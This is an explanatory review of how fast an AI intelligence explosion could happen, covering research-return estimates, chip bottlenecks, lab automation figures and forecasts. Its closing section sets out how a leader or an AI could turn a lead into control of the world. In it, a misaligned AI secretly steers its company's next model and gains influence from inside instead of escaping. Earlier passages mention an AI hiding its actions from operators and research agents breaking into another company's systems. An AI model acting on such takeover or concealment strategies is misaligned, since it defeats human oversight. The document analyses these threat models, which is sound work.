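Forethought's Eth and Davidson looked at a wider set of fields. Epoch AI had estimated r at 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After adding gains that these figures leave out, such as new capabilities, they put r for AI software at about 1 to 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips, so their range includes both a fizzle and an explosion.

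### The jump when AI takes over the research

Full automation would also raise the pace of progress in one step, before any further acceleration. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden imagine a company replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast, which would give it 900 times as much research labour. They expect software progress to speed up by only 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, because the AIs would share the same chips for experiments and would partly duplicate each other's work. They based this partly on a survey of five AI researchers, whose guesses for the speed-up in overall AI progress ranged from 2 to 20 times.

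Their median for r is 1.2. They start with 1.4 for image recognition and double it because more efficient training also produces a more capable model. They raise it to about 4 to include improvements made after training. They then lower it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments stops growing, and to 1.7 because researchers can no longer pick the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware brings. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because many of the best remaining ideas will already have been found by the time AI takes over the research.

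Every step in estimating r is a judgement call, and small changes are enough to move r to the threshold. The estimate includes a multiplier of 2 for the effect of more capable models, a compromise between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. Using 1.7 would lower the final estimate to about 1.0, which is the threshold.

At the median values, including a λ of 0.6, each doubling of software makes further progress only about 3.5% faster, so nearly all the speed comes from the initial jump. An eightfold jump followed by steady progress would therefore make takeoff much faster, even without a software intelligence explosion in the strict sense, with r well above 1.

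Davidson and Houlden ran simulations across their whole range of assumptions and compared the results with the recent pace of AI progress from chips and software together.

| Progress at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text. Davidson and Houlden think that three years' progress from AI that matches top experts in AI research would produce systems well beyond humans in many fields. If so, a takeoff could last about a year, on the border between fast and slow. They think a thirtyfold speed-up sustained for a year would need a fundamentally new approach to AI.

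How long the explosion lasts depends on how much room software has to improve. Training the first fully automated researcher might take around 10^28 calculations, while a human brain uses perhaps 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. If those figures are right, training could become at least 10,000 times as efficient. Davidson and Houlden add further gains from better data and better learning algorithms than the brain's, and put the total room for improvement at 6 to 16 factors of ten. They admit that much of this is guesswork. Forethought contrasts this with the view of Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that an explosion would last beyond one factor of ten.

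### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

The calculations so far treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of less capable ones. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, objects that this cannot be right for AI research. It would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

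*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each chip on the tasks it can already do, and it includes doing those tasks better. The tasks depend on one another, so a laboratory cannot make up for neglecting some of them by doing more of the rest.

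Tadepalli shows that an explosion needs returns above 1 on both efficiency and capability, and that the lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates in the long run. If AI needs ever less compute to write code but people still have to choose the experiments, they soon limit the pace of progress. If AI can do more kinds of task but becomes no more efficient, the same chips have to be spread over all of them, and the total supply of AI labour does not grow.

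The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year at a fixed level of performance, while the research staff of frontier laboratories grows about 2.4-fold. These rates give returns of 1.07, so each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain acceleration.

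Capability is harder to measure, because nobody outside the AI labs has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses the time horizon measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the AI completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software rather than computing power. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

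On these figures, each doubling of cumulative research shrinks the share of research that only humans can do by a factor of about 2.5. If AI labour were unlimited, humans could then support about 11 times as much research as before, because fewer tasks would need them. That is 3.45 doublings, so the capability returns are 3.45. The margin is less secure than it looks, because Tadepalli's central estimate of the spread of task lengths rests on just 15 tasks of more than four hours. None of these had a measured length above 18.5 hours, while serious research projects take months.

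Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. In another 37% only capability improved fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in 7% neither did. He warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to support such an estimate.

The more robust result is that efficiency returns are the more likely obstacle to an explosion, since they were the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations. They are so close to 1 that a modest error in the rate of efficiency progress would change whether an explosion is predicted. Published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of more than ten. Falling prices for open models suggest that software makes AI 3.2 times as efficient each year, which would put efficiency returns at 1.36. A study that retrained older architectures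 found only a 2.6-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 from innovations that help equally at every scale, which would put them at about 0.1.

Most of the historical gain in that study came from innovations whose benefits depend on the scale of training. Such progress might stop if the supply of chips stopped. According to Tadepalli, learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model, and learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Explosions occurred in 85% of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress and in none of those in the slowest fifth.

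His model leaves out some important possibilities. It may overstate the speed of takeoff because it uses chips only to run AI researchers, although real laboratories also need them for experiments. It may also understate the speed because humans always keep some share of the tasks, however small, and because it would treat an AI with much better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue as only more efficient. Forecasters who expect a very fast takeoff often put great weight on such judgement.

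### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If progress needs a fixed amount of computing power for every unit of thinking, millions of extra AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting to run experiments. The central dispute about a software intelligence explosion is probably whether more thinking can replace experiments.

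In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research computing power and staff. This measures how readily companies switch between the two when their relative price changes. If it is above 1, the two are substitutes, and AI labour could keep driving progress on a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one holds progress back. In that case, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

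Two ways of counting computing power gave opposite answers about whether researchers can substitute for it. Counting raw calculations gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which clearly indicates that they can. Calculations became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, and laboratories shifted their spending towards them. Counting near-frontier experiments instead gave −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments. Frontier models grew so fast that an experiment close to their size became more expensive relative to wages, yet laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments.

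The data are not enough to tell which of the two is right. There are 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. For every observation, Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much computing power as training, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. In the version with near-frontier experiments, this amounts to assuming that the number of experiments a company could run never changed, and they concede that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The favourable result also depends on how they calculated the price of computing power. When they used a different method, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements.

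Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case where a shortage of chips slows progress but never stops it. Computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so they attribute only a third of past progress to research labour. This means dividing all their estimates of r by three, which puts them all below 1. Davidson and Houlden also make this assumption, but they attribute half of past progress to labour and add the gains from capability and post-training, so they still arrive at 1.2.

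The main reply is that better software reduces the computing power that experiments need. If an improved algorithm can train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can run experiments at that level. This reply works if such experiments remain informative, but not if researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Laboratories will use the same improvement to train larger models, so an experiment at that scale will still take the same share of their chips.

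The reply therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what works in large models from small ones. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI systems doing the research might also choose experiments more carefully, catch bugs before running an experiment and stop it as soon as the result is clear. However, a fixed ability to extrapolate from small experiments gives only a one-time gain. To keep progress accelerating with a fixed number of chips, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, or shift to research that needs few experiments.

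Recent experience inside laboratories does not yet separate the effect of AI agents from that of computing power. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026 as the use of AI agents spread, but the company's computing power had also grown considerably. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

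### Data and long training runs

AI models have learned mostly from internet text and demonstrations by human experts. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. People may also be unable to produce useful demonstrations for an AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have partly avoided these limits by letting a model attempt problems and training it on the attempts that a computer can confirm as correct.

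An AI can get data on AI research by changing a training algorithm, running it and seeing whether the result improved. In biology, many answers come only from slow and expensive laboratory work. A shortage of data may therefore not stop the feedback loop in AI research, but it may still limit what the resulting AI can do in other fields. An AI could become far better than any human at designing AI while remaining closer to human level in fields where checking an answer takes months.

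Training time also limits how fast takeoff could be. The largest training runs can last three months or more. If every generation of AI needed one, there would be at most about four generations a year, however clever the researchers were. Progress could still be rapid if each generation were a large advance on the last, but AI could not go from human level to superintelligence in days.

Laboratories can partly get around this by improving an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. They can also use gains in efficiency to finish sooner. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company can make its next run a third as long and still train a model with the equivalent of ten times as much computing power. Forethought's Davidson and Houlden simulated a version of this trade-off by requiring training time to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubled. This requirement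 hardly changed their results, because the laboratory gives up only about one doubling in six to shorten its training runs. Chan and colleagues are more cautious, saying that nobody has direct evidence on how far such methods can go.

Even with very short training runs, some discoveries have to come before others. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard equation puts no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it predicts almost instant progress from a sudden and enormous increase in researchers. In reality, even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Economists have tested the equation on economies in which research grows by a few percent a year, so its predictions for a workforce that grows a thousandfold in a few years are speculative.

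### How much AI research is already automated

AI now does a substantial part of AI research, but humans still direct it. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote a few percent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. To measure more than coding, Anthropic divided its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The share that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from about 1% in early 2026 to 26% in August.

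OpenAI's figures show a similar change. Until June 2026, AI agents in its research organization worked fewer hours in total than the human staff. By mid-August, they were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human worked, and the median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay. OpenAI concluded that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

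Counting hours of work overstates what the agents contribute, since an agent's hour may be worth much less than a researcher's. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a tiny part of what the agents produce. Over the six months before the report, the agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the tasks they completed successfully that would take a human four to eight hours.

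Tests of research skill also show rapid improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a benchmark that tests whether AI systems can reproduce published research results. They succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work on tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR's tests can measure. But according to Chan and colleagues, the newer GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's own research that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

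The more AI speeds up some research tasks, the more the remaining tasks limit the overall pace, an effect known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, because AI writes code faster than people can check it. If AI did 26% of research work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to do 90% of the work instantly.

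Hard tasks slow the loop less if AI keeps taking them over. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Davidson, Basil Halperin and others, which found that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could produce explosive growth even though some tasks lag behind. Tadepalli's capability returns of 3.45 also suggest that the human share of the work is shrinking fast enough for this to happen. But both results depend on how automation proceeds from here, and nobody has good data on which research tasks will take longest to automate.

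Laboratories might also choose to keep people involved. Davidson and Houlden assume that a company never pauses to understand what its AI has discovered or to check that it is safe. But OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A company loses little progress in such a pause when software doubles every few months. If progress were ten times faster, two weeks would bring as much progress as about five months do today, and a company that feared its rivals would find it much harder to stop.

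Chan and colleagues judge that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. METR's time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that trend continues, AI would be completing research projects of several months by the middle of 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

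## What else is cited for fast and for slow takeoff

People expected a fast takeoff long before anyone tried to estimate r, and some still expect one even if using AI to do AI research accelerates progress only weakly. The oldest evidence they cite is human evolution.

### From apes to humans

Yudkowsky infers from the difference between humans and chimpanzees that a small change in the design of a mind can greatly widen what it can do. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human brain and has much the same parts, but only humans have built nuclear reactors and spacecraft. The two lines separated several million years ago, a short time by evolutionary standards. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky notes that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, and that the brain it produced for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans was also good enough for nuclear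 physics. If AI researchers hit on a similar change, their next system could be far more general than the last.

Christiano replies that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, so skill at science could change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers aim at usefulness directly, so he expects it to improve more steadily. He concedes that this reply is a bit weaker for differences between people. The mathematician John von Neumann had a brain of roughly ordinary size, and evolution came closer to selecting for technical skill in humans than in chimpanzees.

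Yudkowsky answers that humans prove a small step can lead to very general ability, whatever evolution was selecting for. But this is a single case, and it doesn't show how long researchers would need to find such a step or how useful their earlier systems would be by then. Yudkowsky observed in 2021 that GPT-3 already handled a wide range of problems in a shallow way, which no animal had done. Language models have since become more capable over several years of releases, so AI has not so far followed the path from ape to human.

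### Games

DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go only by playing against itself. One version went from about the level of the thousandth-best human to slightly above the best in roughly 25 hours of training. Supporters of fast takeoff conclude that the range of human ability is narrow and that a learning system can pass through it quickly.

The same progress took many years in both chess and Go when measured across successive programs. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), a survey of past technologies, found that the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 never jumped by more than ten years' worth of earlier progress. Progress in Go was less smooth. Yudkowsky points out that AlphaGo, the predecessor of AlphaGo Zero, broke the earlier trend with only a few new ideas.

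The 25 hours cover only the training of a finished design, while the years include the time researchers spent finding it. A takeoff would resemble the training run only if developers trained a design capable of superintelligence before any weaker design had become very useful. Go also suits this kind of learning unusually well, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the winner is always clear.

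Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, estimates that even in Go, reaching a strongly superhuman level takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power as reaching a skilled human level, if developers adapt the program to each scale. A company that already trains its best model on most of its chips couldn't increase its computing power that much overnight.

### Whether a slightly worse AI comes first

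Christiano's main argument for slow takeoff is that a slightly worse AGI will come first and have almost as large an effect. This rests partly on a claim about investment. If a company can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have raised half as much to train one that merely transforms the world. Somebody would probably have done so to earn six months of enormous profits.

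Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse version will come first but denies that it will have nearly the same effect. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. An AI's behaviour could also change abruptly when its abilities change only slightly. A misaligned AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing has reason to behave well, because its operators would catch it, but once it can hide everything it has reason to act against them.

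Yudkowsky's clearest example is the first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago. An hour before it reached criticality, the pile of uranium and graphite was almost identical but could not sustain a chain reaction. Whether the reaction sustains itself depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the average is 0.999, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value over 10,000 generations, while at 1.001 it grows about 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky expects self-improving AI to have a similar threshold, with mediocre self-improvement coming perhaps a month before great self-improvement.

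However, a reactor responds quickly because a generation of neutrons lasts only a fraction of a second, while a generation of AI currently takes weeks or months. The corresponding threshold for AI software is r = 1, and when r is only slightly above 1, progress takes years to become ten times as fast. Crossing the threshold would therefore cause a sudden change only if AI improved itself in very short cycles or r rose far above 1 at once.

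### How often technologies have jumped

Christiano thinks most technologies support his argument, with nuclear weapons the biggest exception. AI Impacts tested this by looking for jumps in 38 trends across about 21 areas of technology. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. For example, if a record had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, that was 100 years of progress in 5, or a jump of 95 years.

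| Development | Measure | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 years |
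| AlexNet, an image-recognition program, 2012 | Share of images labelled wrongly | Under 10 years |

The survey found 88 jumps of at least ten years, but many of them were in trends too irregular for a jump to mean much. Only ten events caused a clear jump of a century or more. These affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%, and accounted for about 14% of all progress in the average trend. AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound.

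In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere looked at a broader set of 50 technologies and, using a looser standard, judged that 12 had a big discontinuity. If a third of those 12 would count as large and clear under AI Impacts' rules, the rate falls from 24% to 8%. Large jumps are therefore uncommon, but not rare enough to rule out for AI.

The causes of the jumps matter as much as their number. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains that aircraft had been getting faster for years but could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ships, so the record jumped. Anyone comparing the range and speed of rockets with those of aircraft could have predicted the later jump from missiles. This supports Yudkowsky's view that steady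 technical progress can have a sudden effect. An AI might likewise improve steadily at a task for years before it becomes reliable enough to do the whole job alone.

Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the measure and on the trend it is compared with. A ship could deliver a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner than the first transatlantic cable could. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if one extends the accelerating curve that warships had followed. A software intelligence explosion could follow a similar curve and so be fast without being discontinuous. The rarity of jumps is therefore much weaker evidence against a fast takeoff than against a discontinuous one.

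### A simpler, more brain-like method

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argued in 2025 that large language models will never become superintelligent. He expects a different method to produce superintelligence with very little computing power. His evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he considers to be more or less a single learning algorithm repeated many times. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, so he infers that the algorithm is fairly simple. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design.

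Byrnes guesses that an AI using this algorithm could learn and run at human level on a single gaming graphics card. Training it would take about a thousandth of the computing power developers used for language models in 2022. He expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first version that does anything impressive and superintelligence. He says *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, assumes millions of person-years for the same gap.

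He thinks this gap is so small mainly because he believes intelligence has a fairly simple core, which language models lack. He adds that most of the work comes before the gap begins. A new method will attract little attention until it can do things that language models can't, and he thinks any missing ingredient that would keep it from superintelligence would also keep it from doing those things. This kind of takeoff would not depend on AI doing AI research, so neither a low r nor a shortage of chips would prevent it.

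Greenblatt replies that the first versions of a new method would be inefficient. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research by running a cruder version on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also make the new method useful earlier by combining it with language models or training it partly on human text. He notes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, yet developing them took many years.

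Other critics argue that evolution can only build a brain from parts that are useful on their own, so AI researchers should also benefit from each part they copy. A defender of Byrnes's view replies that someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed steam engines by way of simpler working machines.

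The human brain is good evidence that better learning algorithms exist, but much weaker evidence for Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years, since nobody knows the algorithm. Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, like programming software or search engines, but they now do a substantial part of AI research.

Byrnes had also compared his undiscovered algorithm to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that might have a simple solution nobody had found. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's language model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. A brain-like method could still arrive suddenly, but language models would probably help to find it, and the world would already have very capable AI.

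### Jump, acceleration or neither

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a more direct test of whether AI progress is smooth. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen at a steady rate of about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. Models without such training improved by only 6 points a year.

The first reasoning models caused a small jump as well as faster growth. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points more than the best model from three months earlier, which put it about ten months ahead of the old trend. After o1's release in December 2024, each new record through June 2026 beat the previous one by at most 3.2 points, which is less than three months of progress at the new rate.

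Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration slightly earlier, to April 2024, and finds that the growth rate rose by 90%. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete shows a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, beating the 169 of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*. A line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini would have reached about 167 by then, so Fable 5.2 was about six months ahead of the trend. Part of that lead may come from a change in scoring, since Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* had listed GPT-6 Astra at only 166. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record within days. This may be the start of another acceleration, but two models released so close together can't establish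 a new trend.

Progress in mathematics was much more abrupt. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 solved less than 10% of tier 4 in early 2026. Fable 5, released that June, solved 88%.

Some of this rise may come from corrections to the test. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI's corrections raised scores across the board, so results from before and after the audit are not comparable. Scores on any single test can also rise sharply while ability improves steadily. If most of the problems are about equally hard, a small improvement can take a model from solving few of them to solving nearly all of them.

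But AI did improve faster in mathematics than elsewhere. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 points for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, a difference of about five months of progress at the recent pace. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The leap of 2026 was therefore largest in mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, and it did not carry over fully to ordinary office work.

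The record shows an acceleration in 2024, steady progress for about two years and a leap in one field, but no general jump. However, a straight line on the ECI is compatible with rapid growth in what AI can do, since the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling every few months over the same period. People also did most of the AI research behind this trend, so its smoothness is poor evidence about what would happen once AI does nearly all of that research.

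### Slow adoption

Companies often take years to reorganize around a new technology, and regulators can take longer. The survey of AI researchers reviewed by Sarma and colleagues suggests that many experts expect a long delay between machines that outperform humans at every task and the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to adopt the machines. The median date for full automation was 2116, 69 years after the median for such machines. Both answers are unstable. The date for full automation was 2164 in the previous survey, and rewording a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

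Yudkowsky uses slow adoption, usually an argument for slow takeoff, to argue for a fast one by Christiano's economic test. AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day helps little if trials and approval take most of the time. AI that could build houses cheaply won't do so where building them is illegal. If such barriers hold back every system before superintelligence, world output won't double over four years before superintelligence arrives.

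Christiano expects a stage in which AI takes a moderate time to deploy, because today's AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick. For example, an AI that can learn a job by reading a company's documents requires less reorganization at the company than one that needs new software for every task.

AI companies also adopt AI much faster than the wider economy does, as the rapid spread of OpenAI's research agents in mid-2026 shows. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore does little to delay superintelligence and leaves everyone else less prepared for it.

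### Hard problems and slow tests

A superintelligence would still have to test many of its ideas, and testing takes time. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models intelligence as the ability to choose which hypothesis to test next. With probability β, an agent picks the best available hypothesis, and otherwise it picks one at random. If a share p of the hypotheses would work, the chance that its next test succeeds is

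β + (1 − β) × p

The table compares a weaker agent, with β = 0.1, and a far more intelligent one, with β = 0.9.

| Share of hypotheses that work | Weaker agent succeeds | Stronger agent succeeds | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 55% | 95% | 1.7 times |
| 1 in 10 | 19% | 91% | 4.8 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 90% | 8.9 times |

Intelligence helps most when nearly all the hypotheses are wrong. But even an agent that always picks the correct hypothesis has to wait for each test result. If a test takes a month, the stronger agent makes at most one discovery a month, although that is nine times as many as the weaker one makes. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect agent needed about 9 units of time to make every available discovery in a digital field, where tests were quick, and 902 units in a physical field, where each test took 100 times as long. Luuk calls this a dilemma for fast takeoff,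 because a large advantage from intelligence does not necessarily mean rapid progress.

The ceiling of nine follows from the assumption that the weaker agent already picks the best hypothesis a tenth of the time. When Luuk compared the stronger agent with one that does so less than once in a thousand tries, the ceiling rose to 1,000, and the largest advantage in the simulations was about 82. The model also fixes how long a test takes, but a superintelligence might invent quicker tests, run many at once or replace some with calculations.

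The simulations also don't show that the most uncertain problems are the slowest to test, since Luuk set uncertainty and testing time separately. In the digital field, where tests were also quick, the stronger agent was 8.6 times as fast as the weaker one. Luuk accepts that digital fields are an exception, and AI research is largely digital apart from its long training runs. Luuk's argument therefore applies more to how fast a superintelligence could develop physical technology than to how soon one could exist.

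### Forecasts of takeoff length

The most detailed published forecast of takeoff length is *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), from the *AI 2027* team. It starts from a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding that the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply, and ends at an AI vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. For each step in between, it estimates how long human researchers would need with a fixed stock of chips, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

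| Step | Humans alone | Speed-up from AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 times | 4 months |
| To an AI vastly better at AI research than any human | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | 4 months |
| To superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | 5 months |

The median total is about one year, which is on the border between fast and slow. It depends heavily on very large speed-ups in the later steps. If AI never made research more than 25 times as fast, the last two steps would take more than four and a half years instead of nine months. Assuming the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. They acknowledge that they relied substantially on intuition, and they published a new model in December 2025.

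Other forecasts measure different periods, so their lengths are not directly comparable.

| Forecaster | What the forecast measures | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder to superintelligence | About 1 year |
| Byrnes | A new method that still looks irrelevant to AGI, to superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |
| Greenblatt | Varies with the starting and ending points | 6 months to a few years, perhaps a decade |
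| Davidson | AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, to 100% | About 3 years |
| Christiano | Whether output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | About a 1 in 3 chance that it does not |

Christiano's figure comes from Astral Codex Ten's 2022 account of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Although he is the best-known defender of slow takeoff, he thought a fast one quite likely. Kokotajlo gave roughly the opposite odds around the same time, with a 70% chance of a fast takeoff.

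Forecasts also differ because people apply the term AGI to different systems. On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder version in mind, which makes their predicted takeoff longer. For example, two people might both expect superintelligence in 2030, but one counts a 2026 model as AGI and the other counts only a more capable model in 2029. The first would forecast a four-year takeoff and the second a one-year takeoff.

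## What it takes to turn a lead into control of the world

To control the world, a company with a lead in AI, or its AI, would have to make governments and armies comply and then keep anyone from reversing the result. A lead does not by itself give anyone power over other people. A company with a superintelligence on its servers would still depend on its electricity supplier and its chip makers, and the police could switch the servers off.

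### What the leader would need

The table lists what could turn a lead into control. A leader might not need all of it. For example, a leader that already had the government's support would not have to defeat the government's army.

| Requirement | What it achieves | Time needed once superintelligence exists |
|---|---|---|
| Superior hacking | Disables or takes over rivals' computers | Perhaps weeks or months |
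| Superior weapons | Defeat rivals' armed forces | Probably years, since someone has to build them |
| Protection from nuclear retaliation | Makes it safe to attack or threaten a nuclear power | Probably many years, but less after a sudden breakthrough |
| Factories and robots | Supply weapons and let an AI survive without people | About two years in the *AI 2027* scenario |
| Support from people in power | Makes it unnecessary to defeat them | Months in *AI 2027* |

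All these times are guesses. Hacking could be quickest because it takes only computers, but shutting down an army's networks for a week would not give the attacker control of the country. The attacker would have to follow up with forces or supporters of its own before the defenders repaired the damage.

Building factories takes longer. In *AI 2027*, superintelligence exists by the end of 2027, but the AI does not openly take over until 2030. It first directs people to build robots, which then build factories that make more robots. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that the time such an economy takes to double is hard to predict. The doubling time matters because a thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, which is five years if the number of robots doubles every six months and ten months if it doubles every month.

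The obstacles to taking control depend on who has the lead. A state already has an army, police and the power to tax, so its main obstacle is other states, some of which have nuclear weapons. A company or small group has the AI but no army, and its government could seize its computers. An AI acting for itself has no property or legal authority. It also needs people to run power plants and chip factories until robots can, which is why the AI in *AI 2027* waits so long to move against humans.

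A state or company must also keep control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a hurried intelligence explosion makes this harder. A country could therefore win the race to superintelligence without gaining a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), because the AI would have the advantage instead.

### Taking over from the inside

An AI might not have to defeat its developer or its government if it could gain control of them. In *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI called Agent-4 keeps working at the company that built it rather than escaping. It secretly arranges for the company's next AI to serve Agent-4's goals instead of the company's.

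Lifland argues that an AI could do better by staying inside its company than by escaping. The leading companies own most of the world's AI chips, so a runaway AI would have few to run on, and the AIs still inside the companies would soon overtake it. People would also unite against it if they noticed the escape. By staying, the AI keeps the company's computers and benefits from its good reputation. Managers hand it more and more decisions because it decides better than they do, and within months it makes nearly all the strategic ones. Government offices start using it too because they see how much others gain from it.

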